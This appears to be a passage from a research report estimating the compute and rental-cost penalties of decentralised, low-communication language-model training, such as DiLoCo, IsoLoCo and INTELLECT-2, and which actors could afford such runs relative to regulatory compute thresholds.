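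Backers of the part of the Bittensor blockchain network that hosted Covenant-72B plan to train a trillion-parameter model. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), they kept this plan after a governance crisis and the departure of Covenant's team. Unlike Covenant-72B, the successor project, Teutonic, is a competition. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* explains that participants try to beat the loss of the current best model, and whoever holds the top place collects all the rewards. The first model had 0.9 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a later model from the competition, is still only a hundredth of the planned size.

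This arrangement needs hardly any communication because challengers don't combine their updates, but it could be very wasteful for the same reason. If ten equally equipped challengers train for every one that takes the top place, nine-tenths of the work goes unused and r is 10.

### Why reinforcement learning loses less

Pre-training is the hardest stage to distribute because replicas of the model have to keep merging what they learn. Reinforcement learning, which developers use afterwards to improve a model's reasoning, needs far less communication. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which each machine can do without communicating with the others.

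Prime Intellect used this in INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that it developed from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a cycle with three parts:

1. A trusted central cluster sends its latest weights to volunteers' machines.
2. The volunteers generate attempts at mathematics and coding problems and send back the text, with a short proof that they used the right model.
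3. Validators check a sample of the attempts, and the cluster trains on the accepted ones.

The volunteers' machines performed about 4.5 times as many operations as the cluster and did not need to exchange gradients, so more than 80% of the computing avoided that communication. The rest ran on a single cluster, so there were no distant replicas to drift apart.

The only large transfer was sending out the weights, which came to 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes on average. The chips didn't have to wait for it, because the volunteers kept generating attempts with older weights and the cluster trained on attempts from two or more steps earlier. With shorter answers, a full batch of checked attempts was ready about 22 minutes after each broadcast, and the cluster took about 22 minutes to train on a batch. With longer answers, a batch was ready after 29 minutes and training took 21. The team describes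 the overlap as nearly perfect in both cases but doesn't give a value for U.

Training on attempts from a slightly older version of the model seems to do little harm. Before the main run, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with delays of up to four steps, and its rewards rose as fast as with no delay. A correct solution is still a useful example even if the newer version would have written it differently.

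Checking strangers' work also took much less compute than in Covenant-72B. Producing the proofs slowed the volunteers by about 1%, and a validator can check an attempt up to 100 times faster than a volunteer can generate it. Prime Intellect discarded attempts that failed the checks or came from weights that were too old, so r was above 1 by an unknown amount.

The finished model scored only slightly higher than QwQ-32B, with 78.8 against 76.6 on a 2024 mathematics competition and 64.9 against 64.8 on the 2025 one. These small gains are weak evidence about dispersal, because QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and had less room to improve. The evidence that p is close to 1 therefore comes mainly from the 1.5-billion-parameter test. INTELLECT-2 also depended on a central cluster for nearly a fifth of its computing, and on a base model that someone else had already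 paid to pre-train.

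## How does the penalty grow with many small sites?

The learning penalty (p) rises with the number of replicas, slowly up to about 16 and much faster after that, at least in small models. Merging more replicas loses more of what each one has learned. Small sites may also lack the memory for a model of the right size, and all the sites have to share the limited amount of text that a training step can use well. Estimates for hundreds or thousands of sites are extrapolations and vary widely.

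### Averaging over more replicas

Between synchronisations, each replica learns some things that all the others learn too, and some that reflect only the text it trained on. Averaging the replicas' changes keeps the shared part and cancels much of the rest, so the length of the average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of replicas, M. With 100 replicas, the average is about a tenth as long as each replica's own change, and with 10,000 it is about a hundredth as long.

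Developers can rescale the average to its full length, as Google's team did for Decoupled DiLoCo, but this doesn't remove the problem. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that a 2-billion-parameter model had the same text scores with 8 and 16 replicas, but its average image score fell from 37.6 to 33.6. Without rescaling, the 16-replica model scored 28.2 on images. The team expects the drop to be smaller with larger models and more training text.

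More replicas also make training noisier. In comparisons at equal compute, the replicas usually split a fixed batch, so each one learns from a smaller sample of text. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) analyses a simplified DiLoCo with a basic optimiser in both loops and shows that several replicas produce more noise than one for the same total batch and settings.

Charles and colleagues summarised their DiLoCo runs, which had between one and eight replicas, in a single formula:

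L = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

It gives the learning penalty in two steps:

1. Compute grows with the square of N, so loss falls in proportion to C^−0.04925.
2. Going from one replica to M raises the loss by a factor of M^0.0116. To cancel this, compute has to rise by a factor of M^(0.0116 ÷ 0.04925), so p = M^0.24.

The penalty is then about 1.6 with 8 replicas, 3 with 100 and 9 with 10,000. Epoch AI starts from the same experiments but puts the penalty at 1.5 with 8 replicas and, "naively", at 6 with 10,000, which corresponds to p = M^0.195. The two estimates are close at 8 replicas, where there are data, but the first is 50% higher at 10,000, a scale for which there are no data.

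### What happens beyond eight replicas

Even within its own range, the formula gives the same percentage increase in loss at every model size, although the real gap shrinks as models grow. For eight replicas compared with one, the formula gives a 2.4% higher loss, but the measured gap was 4.0% at 35 million parameters and 1.5% at 2.4 billion. If this were its only fault, the formula would overstate the penalty for large models.

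Charles and colleagues also tested how well four formulas predicted losses at 2.4 billion parameters from smaller models. The simple power law had the largest average error, 0.44%. The best formula, with an error of 0.25%, was

L = A × N^(α + βM) + C

where C is a floor in the loss. They published no constants for it, but its form has a clear consequence. M now stands in the exponent, so every added replica multiplies p by the same factor. A penalty of 1.5 at 8 replicas would become nearly 40 at 64, where the power law gives 2.7. Two formulas that differ by a fifth of a per cent in the tested range therefore disagree about 14-fold at 64 replicas.

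Choosing between them requires experiments with more replicas. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a 178-million-parameter model with up to 128 replicas and a 512-million-parameter model with up to 64. They synchronised every 30 steps and kept total compute the same. They report that earlier studies stopped at about 16 to 20 replicas.

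They also developed a better way to merge updates, called IsoLoCo. The averaged update to a table of weights consists of many independent patterns of change, a few of them much stronger than the rest. IsoLoCo gives all the patterns the same strength before it applies the update. Most of the benefit comes from weakening the strongest ones.

The table compares the power law with the penalties implied by the losses of the 512-million-parameter model. Each penalty is relative to the same method with one replica. The conversion from loss to compute uses the team's colocated models, whose loss fell from 2.881 to 2.633 as compute rose about eightfold.

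| Replicas | Power law (M^0.24) | DiLoCo, measured | IsoLoCo, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 3.1 |

The power law works well up to 16 replicas and then fails. With 64 replicas, DiLoCo brought the 512-million-parameter model to a loss of 2.863. The colocated 178-million-parameter model reached almost the same loss, 2.881, with an eighth of the compute. Comparing these two results gives a penalty of about 7 without relying on a fitted curve.

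DiLoCo's penalty more than doubles between 32 and 64 replicas, so 64 equally equipped sites would need at least as long as 32 to reach the same loss. IsoLoCo's penalty rises by about 40% over the same range, so doubling the number of sites would still shorten the run.

These models are very small, and the gap shrinks as they get larger. With 64 replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 10.9% above that of colocated training at 178 million parameters and 8.7% above it at 512 million. The size of the gap for a model a hundred times larger is unknown. It is also unclear whether IsoLoCo's advantage would carry over to other systems. Google's team tried the merging rule that IsoLoCo is based on, and it did worse than their own, perhaps because Decoupled DiLoCo merges part of the model at almost every step.

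### Sites too small for the model

The cases so far assume that every site has enough memory for the whole model. A model with 70 billion parameters needs at least 840 gigabytes of memory during training. Sites with less can train a smaller model on more text, which is called overtraining. This works up to a point, but it uses compute inefficiently.

The usual way to estimate the cost is the "Chinchilla" loss formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later corrected its constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*:

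L = 1.817 + 482 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.3658

The first term is the loss that no model can go below. The second is the loss from having too few parameters (N), and the third is the loss from training on too few tokens (D).

Suppose a colocated run trains 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. The second term is 0.081 and the third is 0.075, so the loss is 0.157 above the floor (after rounding). Now suppose each site can hold only 20 billion parameters. The second term rises to 0.126, so the third must fall to 0.031 to match the original loss. That takes 16 trillion tokens, over 11 times as many. The smaller model needs less compute per token, but the total is still 3.3 times the original compute.

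| Largest model a site can hold | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Compute relative to the colocated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 100 | 1.3 |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 810 | 3.3 |
| 10 billion | no amount is enough | – | – |

Halving the model requires fairly little extra compute, but the amount climbs steeply as the model shrinks further. At 10 billion parameters, the second term alone is 0.160, which exceeds the 0.157 available, so a model that size could never match the larger one.

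The result depends heavily on the constants. With the original 2022 constants, the 10-billion-parameter model could match the larger one with about 1.5 times the compute. But those constants imply an optimum of about 90 tokens per parameter for a run of this size, which conflicts with the ratio of roughly 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues found by other methods. The corrected constants agree with that ratio and are probably more reliable.

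The penalties from overtraining and merging roughly multiply, because DiLoCo's gap to colocated training hardly changes when the model trains on more text. However, a smaller model takes less compute to run once it is trained. Many developers overtrain for that reason even when they have plenty of memory, and they would not count all the extra compute as a loss.

### When splitting the model helps

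The alternative to a smaller model is to divide a large one among several chips or sites. Dividing it within a site slows training least, because the links there are fast. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 107-billion-parameter model on 160 chips with 40 gigabytes of memory each. OpenDiLoCo, which needs the whole model to fit on one chip, ran out of memory. DiLoCoX divides the layers among the chips within a cluster and sends only compressed pseudo-gradients between clusters, over links that the team slowed to 1 gigabit per second. It processed 357 times as many tokens per second as plain data parallelism over the same links.

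The effect on learning is less clear. After 4,000 steps, the loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for data parallelism. More than half of this gap came from compression, since the loss without it was 4.02. The full gap is nearly 8%. Qi and colleagues call it negligible, but in a fully trained model a gap of that size would correspond to several times the compute. The gap may shrink with further training, so p can't be estimated from this test.

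When a whole site is too small to hold the model, developers have to split the model between sites, which slows training. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B split their models this way, and lost time and work raised their cost multipliers (K) to 1.6 and 1.9 before any learning penalty. K was 1.5 for Covenant-72B, whose participants each held the full model. These runs differed in many other ways, but they suggest that splitting adds up to about a quarter to the chip-hours. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, training a smaller model that fits at each site adds more than that once sites can hold less than about half of the ideal model, so splitting probably takes fewer chip-hours below that point. If every site can hold the ideal model, splitting it across slow links mostly adds delay.

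Splitting the model across sites also reduces the number of replicas. If 1,000 sites formed pipelines of seven, they would hold about 143 replicas instead of 1,000. Even under the mild power law, p would fall from 5.1 to 3.2. That reduction could outweigh the extra waiting, but nobody has compared a pipeline run with so many replicas to a colocated one.

Another option is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised parts, called experts. Epoch AI lists several projects that place different experts on different machines, so that no machine has to store them all.

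### The limit on useful batch size

Larger batches help because they make each gradient more accurate. Beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, the gradient is already accurate enough and extra text in the same step teaches the model little. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* cites a formula from Zhang and colleagues (2024) for this point, with both quantities in tokens:

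B = 17.75 × D^0.47

Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and for a run of that length B is about 8.1 million tokens. Each participant processed about 390,000 tokens per step, so 21 participants would have reached the limit, and a thousand would have exceeded it almost 50-fold.

To stay within the limit, a thousand sites would have to take about 8,100 tokens each, or about four passages of 2,048 tokens. Ten thousand sites would get 810 tokens each, which is less than one passage. Small shares waste chip time in two ways. Chips working on small blocks of numbers spend more of their time moving data in and out of memory and less on arithmetic. Steps also finish sooner, so the same number of steps between exchanges leaves less time to send each message.

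Longer intervals would restore that time, but the model would learn less. Horoi and colleagues lengthened the interval from 30 steps to 240 for the 178-million-parameter model with eight replicas. DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.950 to 3.008, equivalent to a difference of about 1.5 times in compute. IsoLoCo's rose from 2.889 to 2.991, equivalent to a difference of about two times. IsoLoCo's lead therefore shrank from 0.061 to 0.017, so its good results with many replicas may not hold on links that require long intervals.

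DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training, which relaxes the limit somewhat. In the runs of Charles and colleagues, the best total batch grew roughly as M^0.34, where M is the number of replicas. Eight replicas could therefore use about twice the batch of a single replica, but each one's share was only about a quarter of that single-replica batch. If the trend continued, 10,000 replicas could use a batch about 23 times as large as a single replica's, and each one's share would be about 1/440 of the single-replica batch.

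Newer optimisers help too. *Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimiser needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, and that this advantage holds or grows at large batch sizes. But colocated runs get the same benefit, so the gap remains.

### The cost multiplier by number of sites

Combining these penalties with the losses from waiting and unused work gives a rough range for K. The estimates for tens of sites or more use 32, 300 and 3,000 replicas, and they rest on these assumptions:

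- **Low:** The penalty starts from the 1.36 that Charles and colleagues' losses imply for eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters, and grows as M^0.15. Waiting and unused work multiply it by 1.2, as in INTELLECT-1.
- **Middle:** The penalty follows the joint formula, M^0.24. Waiting and unused work multiply it by 1.5, as in Covenant-72B.
- **High:** The penalty comes from the 512-million-parameter model. It is DiLoCo's measured 3.3 at 32 replicas. For larger numbers it continues IsoLoCo's growth between 32 and 64 replicas, which gives 6.7 at 300 and 21 at 3,000. Waiting and unused work multiply it by 1.9, as in Orion-100B.

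With hundreds or thousands of sites, the penalty could exceed the high figures. In the 178-million-parameter model, even IsoLoCo's penalty nearly doubled between 64 and 128 replicas, and ordinary DiLoCo would do worse. The low figures may be too high for very large models, because their replicas seem to lose less when they merge.

All the estimates assume that each site can hold a model of the right size. If each site can hold only half of such a model, K rises by about another 30%. The estimates also assume slow links. With dedicated fibre, K would stay close to 1. Rahman (2026) judges in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the added cost of runs over ordinary connections is economically unattractive for now.

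| Sites | Low K | Middle K | High K | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few data centres (2–4) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Penalty measured up to 10 billion parameters; waiting mostly simulated |
| Tens (32) | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6.3 | High penalty measured in a small model; low and middle extrapolated from 8 replicas |
| Hundreds (300) | 2.8 | 5.7 | 13 | Extrapolated |
| Thousands (3,000) | 3.9 | 10 | 40 | Extrapolated, with batches probably beyond the useful limit |

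## What does the penalty add in time and money?

A developer can get the extra chip-hours that a dispersed run needs by training for longer, using more chips, or both. At late-2026 rents, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP on a single cluster costs about $19 million to train. A cost multiplier (K) of 1.25 raises that to $24 million, a K of 3 to $57 million, and a K of 6 to $114 million. Savings from cheaper chips can plausibly cover the increase at a K of 1.25, but rarely at 3 or 6 unless someone else is paying for the hardware.

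A K of 1.25 is slightly above the range estimated for a few large data centres. Values of 3 and 6 are close to the middle estimates for tens and hundreds of sites, respectively.

### Longer runs or more chips

With the same number of chips, a 90-day run takes K times as long. That means 113 days at a K of 1.25, 270 days at 3 and 540 days at 6. At a K of 6, a rival who starts on the same day with one cluster finishes 15 months earlier.

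Epoch AI points out that developers can also make up for the penalty with larger clusters. For a run with a K of 3, tripling the chips would cut the length from 270 days to 90 for the same number of chip-hours, provided the new chips go into existing sites, which keeps K at 3. If they go into new sites, more replicas have to be merged and the learning penalty rises. Under the joint formula that Charles and colleagues fitted, the penalty grows as M^0.24, where M is the number of replicas, so the length of the run shrinks only as M^−0.76. Cutting a run from 270 days to 90 then takes 4.2 times as many sites, not 3, and cutting one from 540 days to 90 takes 10.6 times as many. The chip-hours rise to 4.2 and 10.6 times those of a colocated run.

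The useful batch size also limits how many sites can join. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^25 FLOP trains a model with about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. The critical batch size for that much text is about 18 million tokens. That gives each of 300 sites an ample 59,000 tokens per step, but each of 30,000 sites only about 600. Ten times as much compute raises the critical batch size only 1.7-fold, to about 30 million tokens, so the number of sites can't grow in proportion to compute.

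### The longest run worth starting

A developer who can't get more chips today may do better to wait, because a later run can use better hardware, and more of it. Suppose a run would take L years if it started now, and the computing power the developer can obtain grows G-fold each year. If the developer waits w years, the whole project takes

w + L × G^(−w)

years. Waiting brings the finish forward whenever L is longer than 1 ÷ ln G. Past that length, a run is likely to be overtaken by one that starts later.

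Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the leading training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. With G = 5, the longest run worth starting is 0.62 years, or 227 days. A 270-day run is only just over this limit, so delaying it would save at most four days. A developer facing a 540-day run could instead wait 197 days, train for 227 on a larger system and finish on day 424, nearly four months earlier than by starting at once. A model from a longer run would also face stiffer competition when it was finished, because at the same growth rate leading runs become 1.5 times as large over 90 days and 11 times as large over 540.

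The limit is even shorter for decentralised projects if they keep growing at their past pace. Their runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, which implies a maximum of 122 days.

These limits are too strict for a developer whose budget isn't growing. Both growth rates include rising spending as well as better chips, and the amount of computing a dollar rents has grown little. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 chip rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report using data from the trading platform Ornn, puts September 2026 rental prices at $3.28 an hour for an H100 and $6.75 for the newer B200. The B200 is rated at about 2.3 times the H100's speed for 16-bit arithmetic, so each operation cost only about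 a tenth less on it. A startup with a fixed budget therefore had little reason to postpone a run in 2026, however long the run would take.

### Adding chips partway through

The argument for waiting also assumes that a run keeps the chips it started with. A dispersed run can add chips as they become available, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tests how well this works. Google's team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens. Four replicas were always available, and the team added between 1 and 12 more at intervals to imitate chips that are free at night and busy by day. Every run used the same total FLOP, so the extra chips could shorten the training but not add compute to it.

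Half of the FLOP in each run came from periods when the extra chips were available. If those chips speed up training in proportion to their capacity, the training time relative to a run without them is 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ (1 + x), where x is the extra capacity as a share of the original. The time can't fall below half that of a run without them, however many chips are added.

| Extra chips while available | Ideal time | Decoupled DiLoCo | Data parallelism |
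|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 300% | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Decoupled DiLoCo's training times matched the ideal at every level, so an hour on a temporary chip contributed as much to training as an hour on a permanent one. The match is so close that the team may have calculated the times from the number of steps. Average text scores stayed between 60.6 and 61.3, and image scores varied by about a point with no trend.

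Adding up to 100% more capacity slowed data parallelism down. Each time chips joined, the system had to copy the current model to them and then exchange gradients at every step over distant links with no reserved bandwidth. Even 300% more chips cut the training time by only 20%. If the whole delay fell in the periods with extra chips, that run used about 1.7 times the chip-hours of the original.

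The test used a small model and at most 16 replicas, so it doesn't show that thousands of volunteers could come and go with as little loss. But it suggests that a company with spare chips at night could use them to shorten a run with almost no loss. Training that tolerates chips coming and going could also cost less, because chips that their owners may reclaim at any moment are among the cheapest to rent.

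### The rent at each threshold

An H100 performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second runs at about 40% of its rated speed, close to what INTELLECT-1's chips reached between exchanges. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes 25 billion chip-seconds, or 6.9 million chip-hours. About 3,200 chips would take 90 days to do this.

The price of those hours varies. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives two figures for mid-October. An index of completed rentals from specialist cloud companies, weighted toward larger deals, stood at $2.74, and the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) puts the full range at about $2 to $12. The table uses $2.74 because the index is the best guide to what renters paid. At the advertised median, the cost would be 29% higher.

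| K | Chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Rent for 10^25 FLOP | Rent for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (colocated) | 6.9 million | $19 million | $190 million |
| 1.25 | 8.7 million | $24 million | $238 million |
| 3 | 20.8 million | $57 million | $571 million |
| 6 | 41.7 million | $114 million | $1.14 billion |

The two sizes match the European threshold and the threshold that California and New York use. Each row gives the cost of training a model as good as one from a colocated run of that size.

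At a K of 1.25, the penalty is about as large as ordinary changes in market prices. 정 reports that Ornn's H100 price rose by 22% in the month to early September, so a developer who signed a few weeks late could have paid about as much extra as one who split the run across several data centres. A K of 3 or 6 adds far more than such price changes do. Long runs are also more exposed to price changes, since few developers can lock in a rental price for 540 days without committing to a longer contract.

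### How cheap would the chips have to be?

The table uses the same price for every chip-hour, but dispersed runs can use chips that are unsuitable for colocated training. If those chips cost less, the lower price offsets some of the penalty. The two runs cost the same when the dispersed run's price per chip-hour is 1/K of the colocated price, a discount of 1 − 1/K.

| K | Break-even discount | Highest price per H100-hour, against $2.74 |
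|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | $2.19 |
| 3 | 67% | $0.91 |
| 6 | 83% | $0.46 |

Chips without a fast network do seem to rent at discounts of about the first size. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), Elon Musk said in December that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips that don't need high-speed networking, while rents for large, fast clusters were rising sharply. The investor Gavin Baker said companies looking for 1,024 chips or more couldn't find enough even at a premium. Both men gain from high prices for large clusters, since Musk's company SpaceX rents out chips and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia.

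But SpaceX's own prices support the same conclusion. It cut rents on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by up to about 35%, according to SemiAnalysis figures in 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. A 35% discount offsets a K of up to 1.54. That is more than enough for a run split across a handful of good-sized clusters, and just enough for the waiting and unused work in Covenant-72B, before any learning penalty. It is about half the discount needed to offset a K of 3. However, the 35% is relative to SpaceX's earlier prices for the same clusters. The price gap between small and large clusters at any one time, which is what matters here, could be wider or narrower.

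More capacity of this kind is coming. Contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell by 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report. SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply rather than weaker demand. After a change in US export rules, owners of about 300 megawatts of chips previously rented to foreign customers are looking for new tenants. An Nvidia programme is adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly on leases of one to three years. But some of this supply will come in large blocks, such as the 20,000 GB300 chips that buyers can already reserve from February 2027, which would help colocated runs at least as much as dispersed ones.

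Renting older chips would add to the penalty, because they cost less per hour but more for the same work. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists one cloud company's prices for October, with the older A100 at $1.35 to $1.38 an hour and the H100 at $2.73. The A100 is half the price per hour, but the H100 trains models roughly three times as fast, so the same work costs about 50% more on A100s.

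Online marketplaces, where anyone can rent out a machine, have cheaper offers. *GPU rental prices*, from overfeed.news, lists the A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for export to China, at about $0.47 an hour in mid-November. The A800 has a third of an H100's speed, so this is equivalent to $1.40 per H100-hour, 49% below the October index. But there were only two such offers, and a run of 10^25 FLOP with a K of 3 would need nearly 30,000 of these chips for 90 days. Marketplace prices also change too fast to plan around. The price of the cheapest listing for a standard A100 doubled in a week.

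Interruptible chips, which the owner can take back at any time, come closest to offering a large discount on good hardware. In June 2026 an H100 on the marketplace Vast.ai cost $1.93 an hour on ordinary terms and $0.95 on interruptible ones, according to gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA H100 SXM rental price per hour* (2026). That 51% discount is enough to offset a K of 2. Google's test with temporary replicas suggests that low-communication methods suit these chips unusually well. Losing a chip in the middle of a round still wastes some work, though, which raises K and offsets part of the discount. It is also doubtful whether the price would hold if one project tried to rent thousands of these chips at once.

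None of these offers reaches 67%, let alone 83%.

### Idle and donated chips

An owner whose chip would otherwise sit idle pays only for electricity. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or roughly 1 kilowatt with its share of the server and the cooling. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hour of training costs the owner 15 cents, about 95% less than the market rent. At that price, even a K of 18 breaks even. If the owner also donates the electricity, the developer pays nothing at any K, and the penalty affects only how long the run takes and how many donors it needs.

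The discount is a saving only if the chip would otherwise be idle. An owner who could rent it out for $2.74 an hour gives up that money by lending it to a training run, so the discount is a gift of $2.59 an hour from the owner. Projects that pay contributors in cryptocurrency, as Covenant-72B did, move this cost to whoever buys the tokens.

The amount of idle hardware is uncertain. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in the world at the end of 2025 and thinks a significant fraction could be idle for long periods, but it offers no measurement. A run equivalent to 10^26 colocated FLOP, with a K of 6, would occupy about 193,000 H100s, or 1.2% of that stock, for 90 days. Even that share may be hard to find. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 cloud companies had sold out of every type of chip available on demand, and customers held on to what they had despite rising prices.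 Those chips may still be idle between jobs or overnight, but their owners probably won't promise them to a stranger for three months.

Large companies are better placed to use idle chips because they already own them. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta research these methods partly to reuse older hardware. An old chip that is no longer worth putting in a new cluster costs its owner little more than power and space, so a K of 1.25 or even 3 may be acceptable.

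### Cheap contracts for colocated runs

Developers with large clusters also get discounts, and these can be bigger than any available to a dispersed run. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what customers pay for a megawatt of AI computing under contracts of different lengths. Commitments of three to six months cost about $40 million per megawatt per year. Five-year contracts cost between $9.7 million and $18.7 million, or a quarter to just under half as much. Part of the gap may come from older contracts signed when rents were lower.

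A company that trains one model after another can make that commitment. A project that wants chips for a single run usually can't, so it pays two to four times as much per hour. If the project also has a K of 3, its model costs at least six times as much as the company's. To match the company's cost, the break-even discounts of 20%, 67% and 83% must apply to the five-year price, not the $2.74 an hour that short-term renters pay. Interruptible H100s at half the short-term rate still cost at least as much as the five-year price.

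### Costs that K leaves out

K includes only chip-hours, so the dollar figures for dispersed runs are too low. Epoch AI names two further difficulties: managing a mix of devices that join and leave during training, and establishing trust and coordination among their owners. It expects neither to prevent large runs, but it doesn't estimate what they cost.

Network charges are the easiest of the missing items to estimate. Training the earlier model with 290 billion parameters on 32 replicas takes about 330,000 steps at the critical batch size. If the replicas exchange 8-bit messages every 100 steps, each one sends a 290-gigabyte message about 3,300 times, or nearly a million gigabytes in total. If the sites' hosts charged 5 cents per gigabyte sent, the bill for all 32 replicas would be about $1.5 million. Renting the chips would cost about $65 million at the middle estimate of K for tens of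 sites. Even if the learning penalty doubled the number of steps, network charges would be less than 5% of the rent.

Checking strangers' contributions also takes chips, which the K of 1.5 for Covenant-72B excludes. A company training across its own sites can skip these checks. Its central program needn't cost much either. The one in Decoupled DiLoCo only stores and merges weights, so it runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips.

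Staff and software probably cost more than either. Staff have to write programs that work on many kinds of machine, help contributors whose connections fail, and decide what to do when a third of the chips go offline. No project has published a figure for these costs. They take up a larger share of the budget in small runs, because a team of ten engineers costs about the same whether the chips cost $2 million or $200 million.

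Experiments before the final run are another large expense. Baker argues, according to EconoTimes, that total training bills could keep growing even if the final run eventually cost almost nothing, because developers do so much testing before they release a model. Dispersal could add to this testing, since developers also need to tune the outer optimiser and the interval between exchanges. The poor results with nanochat suggest what can happen without that tuning. But most experiments use small models that fit on one cluster, where K is 1. If the final run uses a third of a project's computing and experiments use the rest, a K of 3 raises the total bill by two-thirds instead of tripling it.

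## Which actors can absorb the penalty, and which are priced out?

The penalty for dispersed training is decisive for few actors. Frontier companies can easily pay it, and small groups couldn't afford a large run even on a single cluster. The penalty matters most to firms and donors who can spend tens of millions of dollars but can't get enough chips in one place. Open collectives would lose much of their compute to the penalty, but their bigger problem is finding enough chip owners who will join.

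### The budget test

If a colocated run costs P, a dispersed run that yields an equally good model costs K × P, where K is the cost multiplier. The penalty excludes only actors whose budgets lie between P and K × P. Actors with less can't afford either run, and actors with more can afford both.

At late-2026 rental prices, a colocated training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million. If low-communication training multiplies that cost by 3 (K = 3), the same run costs about $57 million, so the penalty excludes actors who can spend at least $19 million but less than $57 million. An actor with $5 million couldn't pay for the run in either case, and one with $500 million can still pay for it with the penalty.

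Budgets vary far more than K does. Renting a server with eight H100 chips for 90 days costs about $47,000, while OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is about a million times as much, a far larger factor than a K of 3 or even 10, the middle estimate for thousands of sites.

A narrow band of budgets can still hold many of the actors a regulator cares about, because small budgets are more common than large ones. Suppose ten times as many actors can spend at least $20 million as can spend at least $200 million, and that the same pattern holds in between. A K of 3 then excludes two-thirds of the actors who could have afforded the colocated run. The penalty does not affect the far larger number who could not afford that run anyway.

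Actors who own chips choose between training on their largest site and pooling several sites. Pooling helps only if the total number of chips is more than K times the number at the largest site. The middle estimate of K is 3.4 for tens of sites connected by slow links, so an owner with 100,000 chips at its largest site would have to pool more than 340,000 in total to train a better model in the same time.

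### Five tiers of actors

The table applies the test to five tiers of actors. The tiers are a simplification, since real actors overlap and move between them. Most of the resource figures are rough estimates.

"Reach" is the compute a colocated run would need to produce an equally good model, which equals the actor's raw compute divided by K. Every row assumes a 90-day run. Chips are counted in H100-equivalents, based on their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic relative to an H100's. Each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the same rate used to calculate the rents above, or 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days.

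| Tier | Resources | K | Reach (FLOP) | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | Half of 0.6–1.7 million H100-equivalents | 1.1 | 9 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 | Power at one site |
| State under export controls (China) | A quarter of 1.8 million H100-equivalents | 1.1 over fibre; 3.4 over slow links | 1.3 × 10^27; 4 × 10^26 | Supply of chips |
| Well-funded firm or wealthy individual | $50 million | 1 on one cluster; 3.4 across tens of sites | 2.6 × 10^25; 8 × 10^24 | Access to a large cluster |
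| Open collective | 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second | 3.4 | 2 × 10^24 | Willing chip owners |
| Small group, academic or criminal | Eight H100s | 1 | 2.5 × 10^22 | Money |

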